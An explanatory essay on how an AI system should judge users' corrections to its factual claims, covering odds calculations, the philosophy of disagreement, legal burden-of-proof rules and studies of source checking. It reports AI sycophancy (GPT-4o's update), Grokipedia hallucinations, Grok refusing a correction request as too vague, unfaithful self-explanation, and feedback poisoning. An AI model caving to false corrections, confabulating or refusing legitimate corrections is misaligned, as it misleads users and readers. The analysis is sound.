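# How an AI system should rule on users' corrections to its factual claims

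## What it means to rule on a correction

A user correction is a user's statement, with or without evidence, that an AI system's factual claim is wrong. A ruling is the system's decision about that statement. At newspapers and encyclopedias, an editor usually judges factual complaints about somebody else's writing, whereas an AI system often rules on complaints about claims it produced itself.

Suppose a user asks an AI system when a bridge opened, and the system answers 1931. The user replies that the bridge opened in 1932 and links to a page. A librarian could probably settle the matter in ten minutes, but the system has a year from its training, the user's word, and a page it has not yet read. The user may live beside the bridge, or may just be testing whether the system will change its answer.

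### Four rulings and two errors

The system can accept the correction and change the year to 1932, or reject it and keep 1931. It can also accept the correction in part. Suppose the page shows that the mayor cut the ribbon in December 1931 and that cars first crossed in January 1932. The best answer then gives both dates. Finally, the system can mark the claim as disputed if two sources of about equal standing give different years and no other evidence favors either one. This differs from accepting in part because the system has not been able to find out what happened.

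The user has made two claims, that 1931 is wrong and that 1932 is right, and the first can be true even if the second is false. If the bridge opened in 1930, a system that swaps 1931 for 1932 has replaced one mistake with another. In that case, the system should again accept the correction in part, by dropping 1931 without adopting 1932.

A ruling can go wrong in two ways. The system can accept a false correction and, for instance, replace a true date with a false one. Giving up a correct answer because a user disputed it is called caving. The system can also reject a true correction and leave the mistake in place. A system can avoid the first error by never changing its answers, and the second by accepting every correction, so a good score on one means little without the score on the other. Labeling a claim "disputed" can also be wrong. It suggests that a baseless objection to a well-documented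 date has some merit, or that a plainly wrong date might be right.

In many experiments, language models show sycophancy, the tendency to give a user's opinion more weight than its evidence warrants. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, nevertheless give a reason for a system to consider corrections rather than rely only on checking its own work. They deliberately damaged good answers, for example by swapping a name for a related wrong one or by reversing cause and effect, then asked models to improve them with and without feedback of the kind a user might give. A small model fixed 42.7% of the flaws without feedback and 77.9% with it. A larger model fixed 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it.

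The same comparison on feedback from real conversations gave 26% against 53% for the small model and 70% against 89% for the larger one. Those figures are less reliable because an AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. In the damaged answers, the feedback was accurate by design, so the experiment shows that true corrections help a good deal but not how to tell them from false ones.

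### Where the ruling takes effect

In a conversation, a wrong ruling reaches one person. If the system accepts a user's correction to 1932 when 1931 was right, the user leaves with the wrong year they proposed. That can still do harm, since the question might concern a drug dose instead of a bridge, but the harm does not spread unless the user passes the error on.

Shared text is AI-written text that many people read, such as an encyclopedia entry or a note on a social media post. Here one user's correction changes what every later reader sees, and most of them will never know that anyone objected. Four projects matter for this setting:

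- Wikipedia is the encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit in public. It has 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, and almost a million people edit it each year, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. People write it, but its procedures for settling disputes over facts are a model for anyone designing such procedures for AI.
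- Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which users write and rate short notes that add context to posts or debunk them. AI programs may now write notes too.
- Collaborative Notes is a newer experiment within that programme. As Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes it, an AI drafts a note when a contributor requests one, and the system revises the draft as ratings and suggestions arrive.
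- Grokipedia is the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Its language model, Grok, writes and edits the articles, and readers can only suggest changes.

In Collaborative Notes and Grokipedia, then, an AI already rules on suggested corrections to shared text.

Errors in shared text are public, and they can be strange. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found a Grokipedia article that had merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. It gave him 19 years in the minor leagues and then a Pulitzer Prize. Such errors also spread. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a count by the analytics firm Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of other AI systems, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. Fixing the original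 later may not fix the copies. CJR reported on a false AI-written Community Note that people spread as a screenshot before raters had finished rating it.

A ruling has the widest effect when the developer uses feedback to train the model. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If users' reactions feed into the score, a user who objects to the answer 1931 helps shape every later answer, including those about other bridges and unrelated subjects. It is unclear whether the model will become more likely to say 1932 or more likely to agree when somebody objects.

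OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, but it said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

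*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chat models in commercial use, reports related biases. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, and they often gave one at the end of a chat, amid thanks and goodbyes. The developers stopped optimising for such signals directly and kept them as one extra score for ranking candidate answers. Users may also abuse feedback deliberately, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines whether their votes could plant an invented fact in the model that everyone uses.

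Many complaints should affect only the conversation in which they arose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real user feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model put only 47.9% of it in that category. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but the original recipe was not wrong.

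### Where a model's facts come from

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. If "1931" often appears near the bridge's name in that collection, it becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about the bridge's opening. The model's "knowledge" of the date is only this tendency. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the model is trained to produce a plausible continuation rather than a true one.

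Plausible statements are true often enough for models to be useful, but less reliably so when they concern rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that training of this kind produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. They use the example of birthdays. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can only memorise the date, and it learns little from a date that appears once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the freshly trained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

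They also explain that later training does not fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. The system is most likely to give a precise but wrong opening date for a small bridge, which may have only a single line in a county history, while a famous bridge's date appears in thousands of documents. The small bridge is also where a user who lives nearby is most likely to know better than the system.

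Training text can also contradict itself. If half the documents give the year as 1931 and half as 1932, the model's answer may change with the wording of the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this as intra-memory conflict.

Many systems also search the web and place the pages they find in the model's input. The year on a page may contradict the year the model learned in training, and it is hard to predict which one the model will use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage for another, and models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In the other, researchers supplied fluent passages arguing for a false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence in the passage. This is a problem for rulings because a well-written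 false page may sway the model more than a clumsy true one.

The remaining source is the conversation itself. The user's message enters the model as text, just as a retrieved page does, and so do the model's own earlier replies. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a small open model, Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, had answered correctly in two different wordings, pressed it until it accepted a false answer, and then asked again. The model was right in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation still in its input, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral history replaced it. The weights were the same both times, so the model had not lost the correct answers, but the conversation was keeping it from giving them. The models from two other families showed no reliable gap, so these numbers should not be applied to language models in general.

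A system cannot just look up whether it was right. Its weights hold no list of facts with a source beside each, and researchers have had to build separate tools, such as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), to connect a model's output with its training text. Asking the model how it got its answer does not help much either. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the computation inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

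The same researchers found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer by default, and a signal for familiar names that switches it off. If a name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, the signal can still fire, and the model makes something up.

The wording of an answer reveals little about whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models did hedge more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), so a hedge is some evidence of an error, but its absence doesn't show that the answer is right.

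*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But having the same model check again is of limited help, because it still has the same blind spots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked their larger model to choose between two revisions of a damaged answer, only one of which had fixed the flaw. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could repair the flaw unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed a user's feedback to do so. In the bridge example, the system therefore has to check against something outside itself.

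### The steps of a ruling

1. Receive the correction. The system works out which claim the user disputes, what the user proposes instead, and whether the matter is one of fact at all.
2. Weigh it. Before opening the link, the system estimates how likely 1931 was to be wrong in the first place and how far a bare objection should move that estimate.
3. Check the evidence. Does the page exist, does it say 1932, and does it mean this bridge and not an older one at the same crossing? A page that copied its date from another page adds very little.
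4. Decide among the four rulings.
5. Apply the decision. In a conversation this takes one reply. In an encyclopedia the year may also appear in the article on the town, in a list of bridges, and in a sentence about the bridge's fiftieth anniversary.
6. Record what the system decided and on what evidence, so that the next person who writes in about 1932 does not set off the whole inquiry again.
7. Reopen the ruling when new evidence turns up. A scan of the local newspaper from opening day would be a reason to look again, but a tenth message that repeats the claim and links to the same page would not.

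## How much weight a correction deserves

When a user objects that the bridge opened in 1932, the system has to combine that objection with its existing reasons for saying 1931. Probability theory has a rule for this that requires only multiplication.

### The odds rule

Suppose that 5 in every 100 of the system's answers to questions of this kind are wrong. The odds of an error are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. These are the prior odds: how likely the claim was to be wrong, relative to right, before the user objected. The likelihood ratio measures the new evidence. It is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is wrong than if it is right. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds of an error after the system has taken the evidence into account:

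posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*). The example that follows uses illustrative numbers and treats 1931 and 1932 as the only possible years in which the bridge opened.

The first calculation uses only the user's word. Perhaps 6% of users would object and say 1932 if 1931 were wrong, and 2% would do so if it were right, because they misremembered or wanted to test the system. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the prior odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, and the probability of an error is 14%. The probability is low because only 100 of 2,000 such answers are wrong, so users object to 6 wrong answers and 38 right ones.

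Suppose the user links to a page in the county archive, and the system opens it and confirms that it concerns this bridge and gives 1932. If such a page is 60 times as likely to exist when 1932 is the true year, the odds become 60 to 19, or 76%. The 60 replaces the earlier 3 because the user probably took the year from the page, and multiplying by both would count the same evidence twice. If the system then finds a newspaper report that independently gives 1932, with a ratio of 10, the odds rise to 600 to 19.

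| Evidence for 1932 | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an error | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The user's word | 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| A checked archive page | 60 | 60 to 19 | 76% |
| The archive page and an independent source | 60 × 10 | 600 to 19 | 97% |
| The archive page and a copy of it | 60 × about 1 | about 60 to 19 | about 76% |

A travel site that copied its date from the archive page would show 1932 whichever year was true, so it adds almost no evidence. It adds a little if the copyist might have noticed a mistake. The system has to work out the likelihood ratio for each new source given the sources it has already counted. A user who repeats the objection more firmly also adds almost no evidence, since people repeat themselves both when they are right and when they are wrong.

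The prior odds matter as much as the evidence. Kalai and colleagues' work on facts that appear only once in the training text suggests that a system may be wrong about small bridges far more often than 5% of the time. If it is wrong one time in five, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the user's objection alone raises the probability of an error to 43%. For a famous bridge, where the system might be wrong one time in a thousand, the same objection raises the probability of an error to only 0.3%. Even the archive page would raise it only to about 6%, and the system should suspect that the page has a typo or concerns another bridge.

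The ratio of 3 is a guess, but a developer could replace it with a measurement. The developer could check a random sample of answers that users had disputed without evidence, and the share that turned out to be wrong would directly estimate the posterior probability. Different subjects would need separate samples, because users may know much more about their own towns than about medieval history.

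### How sure the system must be before it changes the claim

A probability does not settle the ruling, because one kind of error may do more harm than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong change and *R* the cost of a wrong refusal. If the system changes the claim, it pays *C* whenever the claim was right, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it keeps the claim, the expected cost is *p* × *R*. Changing is therefore cheaper when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

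*p* > *C* / (*C* + *R*)

If a wrong change and a wrong refusal are equally harmful, the system should change the claim once it is more likely wrong than right. An encyclopedia might treat a wrong change as four times as harmful as a wrong refusal, perhaps because each planted falsehood that gets through encourages more. The threshold is then 4 / 5, or 80%, and the archive page's 76% falls just short.

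Keeping 1931 isn't a good choice either when the correction has a 76% chance of being right. If a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a wrong change does 4, the expected harm is 0.76 for keeping the year and 0.96 for changing it. Marking the claim as disputed may do less harm than either. Suppose the label does 0.3 units of harm whichever year is true, because it leaves readers in doubt but doesn't tell them anything false. It then has the lowest expected harm for any probability between 30% and 92.5%, so the system should reject the correction at 14%, mark the claim as disputed at 76%, and accept the correction at 97%. Having this third option raises the threshold for a change from 80% to 92.5%.

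At 76% the system should also keep looking, because one more good source could resolve the dispute. If an independent source with a ratio of 10 supports 1932, the probability that 1931 is wrong rises to 97%. If an equally good source supports 1931, that probability falls to 24%, and the system can remove the label and keep the year.

Wrongly rejecting a correction may also do more harm than wrongly accepting one. Suppose a user says that the maximum dose the system gave for a drug is too high. Leaving a dangerous figure in place could be much worse than lowering a safe one. If it is four times as bad, the system should withdraw the figure while it checks whenever the probability that the user is right exceeds 20%, which takes only fairly weak evidence. But if the user says that the dose is too *low*, the system should demand much stronger evidence before raising it.

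### What disagreement alone is worth

Often the user offers only an opinion. Philosophers have argued about how much someone else's opinion should change your own. They usually imagine two "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it but reach opposite conclusions.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal-weight view, on which you should think your peer as likely to be right as you are. Elga imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If, whenever you disagreed, you were 70% confident that you had picked the winner, then after enough races you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned nothing about who won. An AI system could make this mistake on a huge scale if it recorded every correction it rejected as a user's error and then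 used that record to decide how far to trust users. Its distrust would be based only on its own earlier rulings.

The equal-weight view allows splits other than fifty-fifty. In Elga's exact version, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. If you expected your friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of your disagreements in hot weather, you should be 80% confident that you are right when you disagree in hot weather. For an AI system, the corresponding figure is how often it turns out to be right when users like this one dispute claims like this one, which the developer's sample would show.

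Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this can ignore the evidence both people started with. Suppose a mathematician has found a valid proof, and several colleagues, asked separately, each reject it. Kelly agrees that the mathematician should become less confident, because even a careful person can misjudge a proof without noticing. But the proof is still very strong evidence, and a single doubter shouldn't cancel it. On Kelly's total-evidence view, a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and how other people read it. Kelly gives no fixed rule for weighing the two. If enough people reach their views independently, their opinions can outweigh nearly everything else. But if a dinner companion calculates each person's share as $450 when the whole bill is less than that, the companion's answer deserves almost no weight.

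Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, is closer to Elga. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should now think the two answers about equally likely. High confidence, even with excellent reasons behind it, is not enough to dismiss a disagreement. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, where you have to add three numbers printed on a ticket to find out which entry it represents. You do the sum for your friend's ticket, check the newspaper, and conclude that it lost, but your friend does the same sum and announces a win. You should now be far less confident than a million to one that the ticket lost. This follows from the odds rule, because an adding mistake would hardly ever produce the one winning number, so the announcement has an enormous likelihood ratio.

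In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen argues that before dismissing an objection, you must judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. He calls this principle Independence. It rules out arguing that 1931 is right, so the user is wrong, so the objection is worthless. Under the odds rule, that argument counts the evidence for 1931 twice, once in the prior odds and again as a reason to lower the likelihood ratio.

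Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, gives an example that applies directly to a user's link. Your almanac puts the population of Barcelona above 1.6 million, and your friend's almanac puts it below. You can dismiss your friend's almanac if you know that its publisher pays high-school students to collect figures from random Reddit threads, but not because it disagrees with yours. Likewise, the system may discount a website because of how the site gets its dates, but not because the date it gives, 1932, disagrees with the system's.

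Kelly and Christensen still disagree about people who have misread their evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person, Right, arrives at 20% while another, Wrong, arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and Kelly finds it implausible that Right should rationally have to move as far as Wrong. Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the proper response only to learning that they disagree, and that Wrong still has an earlier mistake to correct. This is a fair defence of splitting the difference, but it doesn't help a system that can't tell which of the two it is, so the system has to go back to the documents.

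### When the two sides know different things

A user and an AI system almost never have the same evidence, and the three philosophers disagree much less in such cases. Christensen describes a friend who thinks you probably had cereal for breakfast when you clearly remember bacon and eggs. You needn't change your mind, because you have evidence your friend lacks, but you should if your friend has the better evidence.

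Elga gives a more precise rule for an adviser whose judgment you trust but who lacks some of your information. You should adopt the opinion the adviser would have after learning what you know. For example, if a weather forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of rain but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding. In symbols, P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X), where H is the claim, P is your probability, P′ is the adviser's, and X is what you know and the adviser doesn't.

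Suppose the user remembers the bridge's fiftieth-anniversary party in 1982, and the system has found a council record showing that the town held the party a year late. The user's belief that the bridge dates from 1932 should then get no more weight than it would after the user had read the record. The system can show the user the record and ask whether it changes their mind. Kelly observes that when a peer disagrees with you, you naturally suspect that they have seen something you haven't, and you ask why. A system that gets a bare "no, it was 1932" should likewise ask how the user knows, which is often better than agreeing or refusing.

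Sometimes a user remembers 1932, the model generates 1931, and neither can produce a source. Kelly accepts that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour their own. A model with no documents in its input is rather like a thermometer, because it has a reading and a track record but no source to re-examine. Elga and Kelly would give much the same advice here, to compare the track records. Kelly's objection to equal weight matters once the model has searched and found sources, because it then has original evidence that a contrary opinion should not erase.

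More people on one side add weight only if they reached their views separately. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence" and gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that most of those trained at Harvard rejected. When students believe something because their teacher believes it, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence of the teacher's belief. Kelly also credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that even two people who have never influenced each other count as one piece of evidence if you know they would respond to the evidence in the same way. So a second copy of the same model adds almost nothing when it confirms the date.

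### Judging a ruling by the evidence at the time

Suppose the system finds the archive page and the independent newspaper report and changes 1931 to 1932. A year later, somebody finds the chief engineer's diary, which proves that the bridge opened in 1931. The system replaced a true date with a false one, but it did not rule badly. About three in every hundred rulings made with 97% confidence will be wrong, and nothing in the evidence it had showed that this was one of them.

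Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply this standard to language models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that whether a model should have changed its answer depends on the support it had at the time, because credible evidence can favour the wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Christensen says much the same about people: "respecting misleading evidence is no rational defect."

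The difference matters a great deal when developers train or score a system. If a user disputes a well-documented date without evidence and happens to be right, judging only the outcome would reward the system for accepting the correction. The system may then accept the next such objection, which is probably mistaken. Punishing it for trusting a good archive that was wrong would do similar damage by teaching it to ignore archives.

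Outcomes across many claims can still be used to check the system's estimates. If it gives a hundred claims a 76% chance of being wrong and only 40 are, its prior odds or likelihood ratios need adjusting. The standard also doesn't excuse a system that never opened the user's link, because it had that evidence and didn't use it. It is harder to decide what other evidence the system should have looked for, and there are several answers in law.

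### Who has to produce the evidence

The burden of proof determines which side must supply evidence and which side loses if there isn't enough. The three legal procedures below each deal with someone who says that a record is wrong. They concern search engines, public registers and credit files, and none was designed for rulings by a language model.

In case C-460/20, two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to remove search results for their names that led to critical articles. They said the articles contained false claims. Google refused, arguing that it did not know whether the claims were accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a press release on the judgment, sets out the duties of each side:

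- The person must show that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only supply evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need a court ruling against the website first.
- The search engine must consider that evidence and all the circumstances, but it need not go looking for facts that the request does not support.
- If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must remove the link. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, it may refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court.
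- If the search engine learns of legal proceedings about the alleged inaccuracy, it must warn its users about them.

The judgment also distinguishes facts from value judgments, which nobody can prove. Under the judgment, the search engine does not have to investigate or organise a debate with the publisher, because that burden might lead it to remove links almost automatically, and the public would lose access to information it had a legitimate need to find.

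Under the same rules, an AI system would have to read the archive page the user sent, but it would not have to search for the newspaper report. It would reject a correction sent without evidence. But the Court's reasons fit Google better than they fit a system that made the claim itself. Google had only linked to other people's articles, and its remedy was to hide a whole article from a search. An AI system can change one sentence, and if it can search the web, checking a date may take it seconds. It could still remove too much, since people could use baseless complaints to get rid of true statements they disliked.

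Ulgen, in *Introductory Note to Case C-460/20*, criticises the judgment for setting a high burden of proof without explaining how a person can meet it. The judgment leaves search engines to interpret "manifest inaccuracy" for themselves. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had wanted the search engine to hear the publisher's side where possible. Ulgen also points to a right that the Court did not discuss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who contests the accuracy of their data can have its use suspended while the organisation checks it. An AI system could similarly withdraw a damaging claim about a living person until it had finished checking it.

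The second European case, C-247/23 (*Deldits*), limits what proof an organisation may demand. VP, an Iranian refugee, obtained asylum in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity, with medical certificates stating that their gender identity was male. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female and later refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. According to the official summary of the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably require, but never for proof of surgery. The court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), adds that a medical certificate may be enough.

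An AI system should therefore ask for evidence in proportion to the claim. Someone who corrects their own job title might reasonably be asked to link to an employer's page, but shouldn't have to upload a passport and a contract. The system should also check the evidence it already has. In the Hungarian case, for example, the authority had accepted the same certificates when it granted asylum. According to the press release, accuracy also depends on the purpose of the record. That principle applies well beyond personal data. If the bridge's entry is meant to record when people could first drive across, the date of the ribbon-cutting is wrong, even if somebody called that day the opening.

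American law on credit files puts much more of the work on the organisation. Section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (*Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code) covers the agencies that compile files on people's debts and payments. When a consumer disputes an item, the agency must investigate free of charge within 30 days, consider all the relevant information the consumer sends, and pass the dispute to whoever supplied the item, such as a bank. It can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends further relevant information during the first 30. The agency must delete or modify any item that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it *cannot verify*.

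This last rule reverses the result of the Google case when there is no evidence either way. If the user merely says that 1931 is wrong and the system can find no source for any year, the system could keep 1931 under the Court's approach but would have to remove the date under section 611. Wikipedia also puts the burden of proof on the editor who wants to keep a challenged statement. The American rule suits claims that a model produces from its weights, because the model has no list of its sources, whereas a credit agency can at least ask the bank. But the rule also lets people remove true statements that are hard to verify. That may be acceptable when the aim is to protect a private person from a false accusation, but it may not be for an article on local history.

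The agency can end an investigation if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for instance because the consumer has supplied too little information. It must then tell the consumer within five business days why it stopped and what information it would need. An AI system could copy this almost exactly. "I can't check this without knowing which bridge you mean" is more useful than a bare refusal. Until Congress rewrote this part of the law in 1996, the law also stated that contradictory information in a consumer's file was not in itself a reason to call a dispute frivolous. An AI system would make the corresponding mistake if it dismissed an objection because its own training favoured 1931.

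If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the consumer can add a short statement to the file, which the agency may limit to 100 words if it helps the consumer write it. Whenever the agency reports the item again, it must note the dispute and include the statement or a fair summary, unless it has reasonable grounds to think the statement is frivolous or irrelevant. In a conversation, an AI system could do something similar by saying that the user disputes the date and why. This is harder in shared text such as an encyclopedia, where printing a statement from everyone who lost a dispute would give a crank as much space as the bridge's engineer. In shared text, the system should describe the disagreement only if the evidence on each side justifies it.

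## Checking the evidence a user supplies

In the odds calculation, the archive page had a likelihood ratio of 60 because the system had opened it and confirmed its contents. Confirming evidence this way takes several checks, and it makes sense to run the easiest ones first. A failed check doesn't always rule out a correction, but it changes what the system should do next.

| Check | What to do if the answer is no |
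|---|---|
| Is the correction specific? | Ask which claim the user disputes, or split the complaint into separate claims |
| Does the source exist? | Ask for a working link, and until then count only the user's word |
| Does it support what the user says? | Give it no weight for the correction, and count it for the original claim if it supports that |
| Is it reliable on this matter? | Lower its likelihood ratio and look for a better source |
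| Is it independent of the other sources? | Count the original and its copies as one source |
| Does the system's own search support it? | Weigh the conflicting sources, or mark the claim as disputed if they balance |

### Whether the correction is specific and the source exists

Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, found that his Grokipedia biography mixed accurate facts with controversies that had never happened. He went through the false claims one at a time in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026). An experienced Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont then sent Grok a link to the post and asked it to confirm what Savage had written and make any corrections needed. According to *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026), Grok refused, calling the suggestion "too vague and broad" and objecting that the only evidence came from the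 article's subject.

Although Belmont's request was vague, the post behind it was specific enough that Grok could have listed its disputed claims or asked Belmont to pick one. Grok did at least explain what was missing when it refused, so Belmont could try again.

The system should next check whether the source exists. A user may cite a book or article that another AI system invented, and experts miss such references too. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found invented references in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *CiteAudit* (2026) breaks the check into steps: extract the title, authors and other details; search for them in stored records, on the web and in scholarly databases; then judge whether they match a real work.

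Models that perform this check often flag real references as false. Kim and colleagues gave models a mixture of real and false references. Working from memory, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false ones but also flagged 15.4% of the real ones. If 5% of users' references were false, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. With database access, GPT-5.1 caught more false references (96.7%, up from 83.7%) but also flagged more real ones (47.8%, up from 41.1%). Models with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. Most models were also too quick to flag papers published after their training ended, which are the sources a user is most likely to cite when the system is out of date.

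The researchers got much better results by running a rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. That combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They developed the program alongside the test, though, so they treat this performance as an upper limit. A system that can't find a user's source should say so and ask for a link, without suggesting that the user made it up.

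### Whether the source supports the claim

A link can lead to a real page about the right people and still not support the claim. Grokipedia's article said that the *National Review* had challenged Savage's coverage of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer who pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge. The footnote led to a real article by Andy McCarthy, a *National Review* writer, but in it McCarthy was answering criticism from Savage and conceded the main point.

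A program that checked only for a working link and the right names would have passed this footnote. A better test is to copy out the sentence that is supposed to support the claim and compare it with the claim. McCarthy's concession would have been enough to show that Grokipedia's sentence was wrong. The system should run this test on its own footnotes as well as the user's.

Sometimes a source supports only part of a claim. Grokipedia cited a law professor's blog post as evidence that Savage's book on the Obama administration was politically biased. The professor had complained that the book included little about military lawyers, but he had also written that he didn't think the omission showed bias against them. The system should have kept his complaint but removed the claim of political bias.

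### Whether models can tell a good source from a bad one

The archive page might exist, concern the right bridge and give 1932, but still come from somebody who is careless with dates. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take reliability into account. They proposed three rules, which they call axioms:

- **Source discernment:** a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
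- **Truth discernment:** a model should change its answer more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth.
- **Correct defence:** a model that is right should keep its answer when a source contradicts it.

In each trial, the researchers asked a question with a numerical answer and recorded the model's reply, the prior *P*₁. They then told the model that a named news site had given the figure *C*, asked for its answer again, and recorded the new reply, the posterior *P*₂. They calculated *C* by multiplying the true answer *T* by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 news sites were real and varied in popularity and reliability. They varied a site's reliability independently of the accuracy of its figure, so they could measure the effect of each.

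The size of the change is |*P*₁ − *P*₂|. Source discernment is the rank correlation between that size and the site's reliability score. A value of 0 means that reliability made no difference, and 1 means that the model always changed its answer more for a better site. Truth discernment uses the same correlation but replaces reliability with the improvement a claim offers:

improvement = |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|

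Suppose a bridge is 60 metres long and the model first answers 50, an error of 10 metres. A site that gives 120 has an error of 60 metres, so switching to its figure would be an improvement of 10 − 60 = −50. A model with good truth discernment would therefore barely change its answer.

Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment was close to zero, ranging from 0.02 to 0.06. When a reliable and an unreliable site made the same claim, models changed their answer more for the reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. The size of the change correlated weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03).

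Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. A negative score means the model tended to change its answer more in response to claims that would make the answer worse. Models that began with a wrong answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it (22.1% of all trials versus 21.3%). They did better at keeping correct answers, though the rate ranged from 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 92% for GPT-5.

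Source discernment did not improve when the researchers told two models that they had searched the web and verified the site's figure, or showed them the figure as a search result. The weak discernment was therefore probably not just a result of the models having only the questioner's word for what the site had published. The original wording is also realistic for user corrections, since users often report what a source says without linking to it.

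Some prompts improved source discernment. Asking the model to rate the source from 0 to 1 before answering, and to change its answer accordingly, raised discernment from roughly 0.03 to 0.089. The ratings were moderately good, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published reliability scores. But the size of the change in the models' answers did not match their ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.46. A developer might therefore do better to collect the rating first and then apply it with a fixed rule.

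Asking models first whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved both measures of truth discernment. Describing the task in the prompt as Bayesian updating, the procedure behind the odds rule, improved source discernment but made models change their answers too readily, including correct ones.

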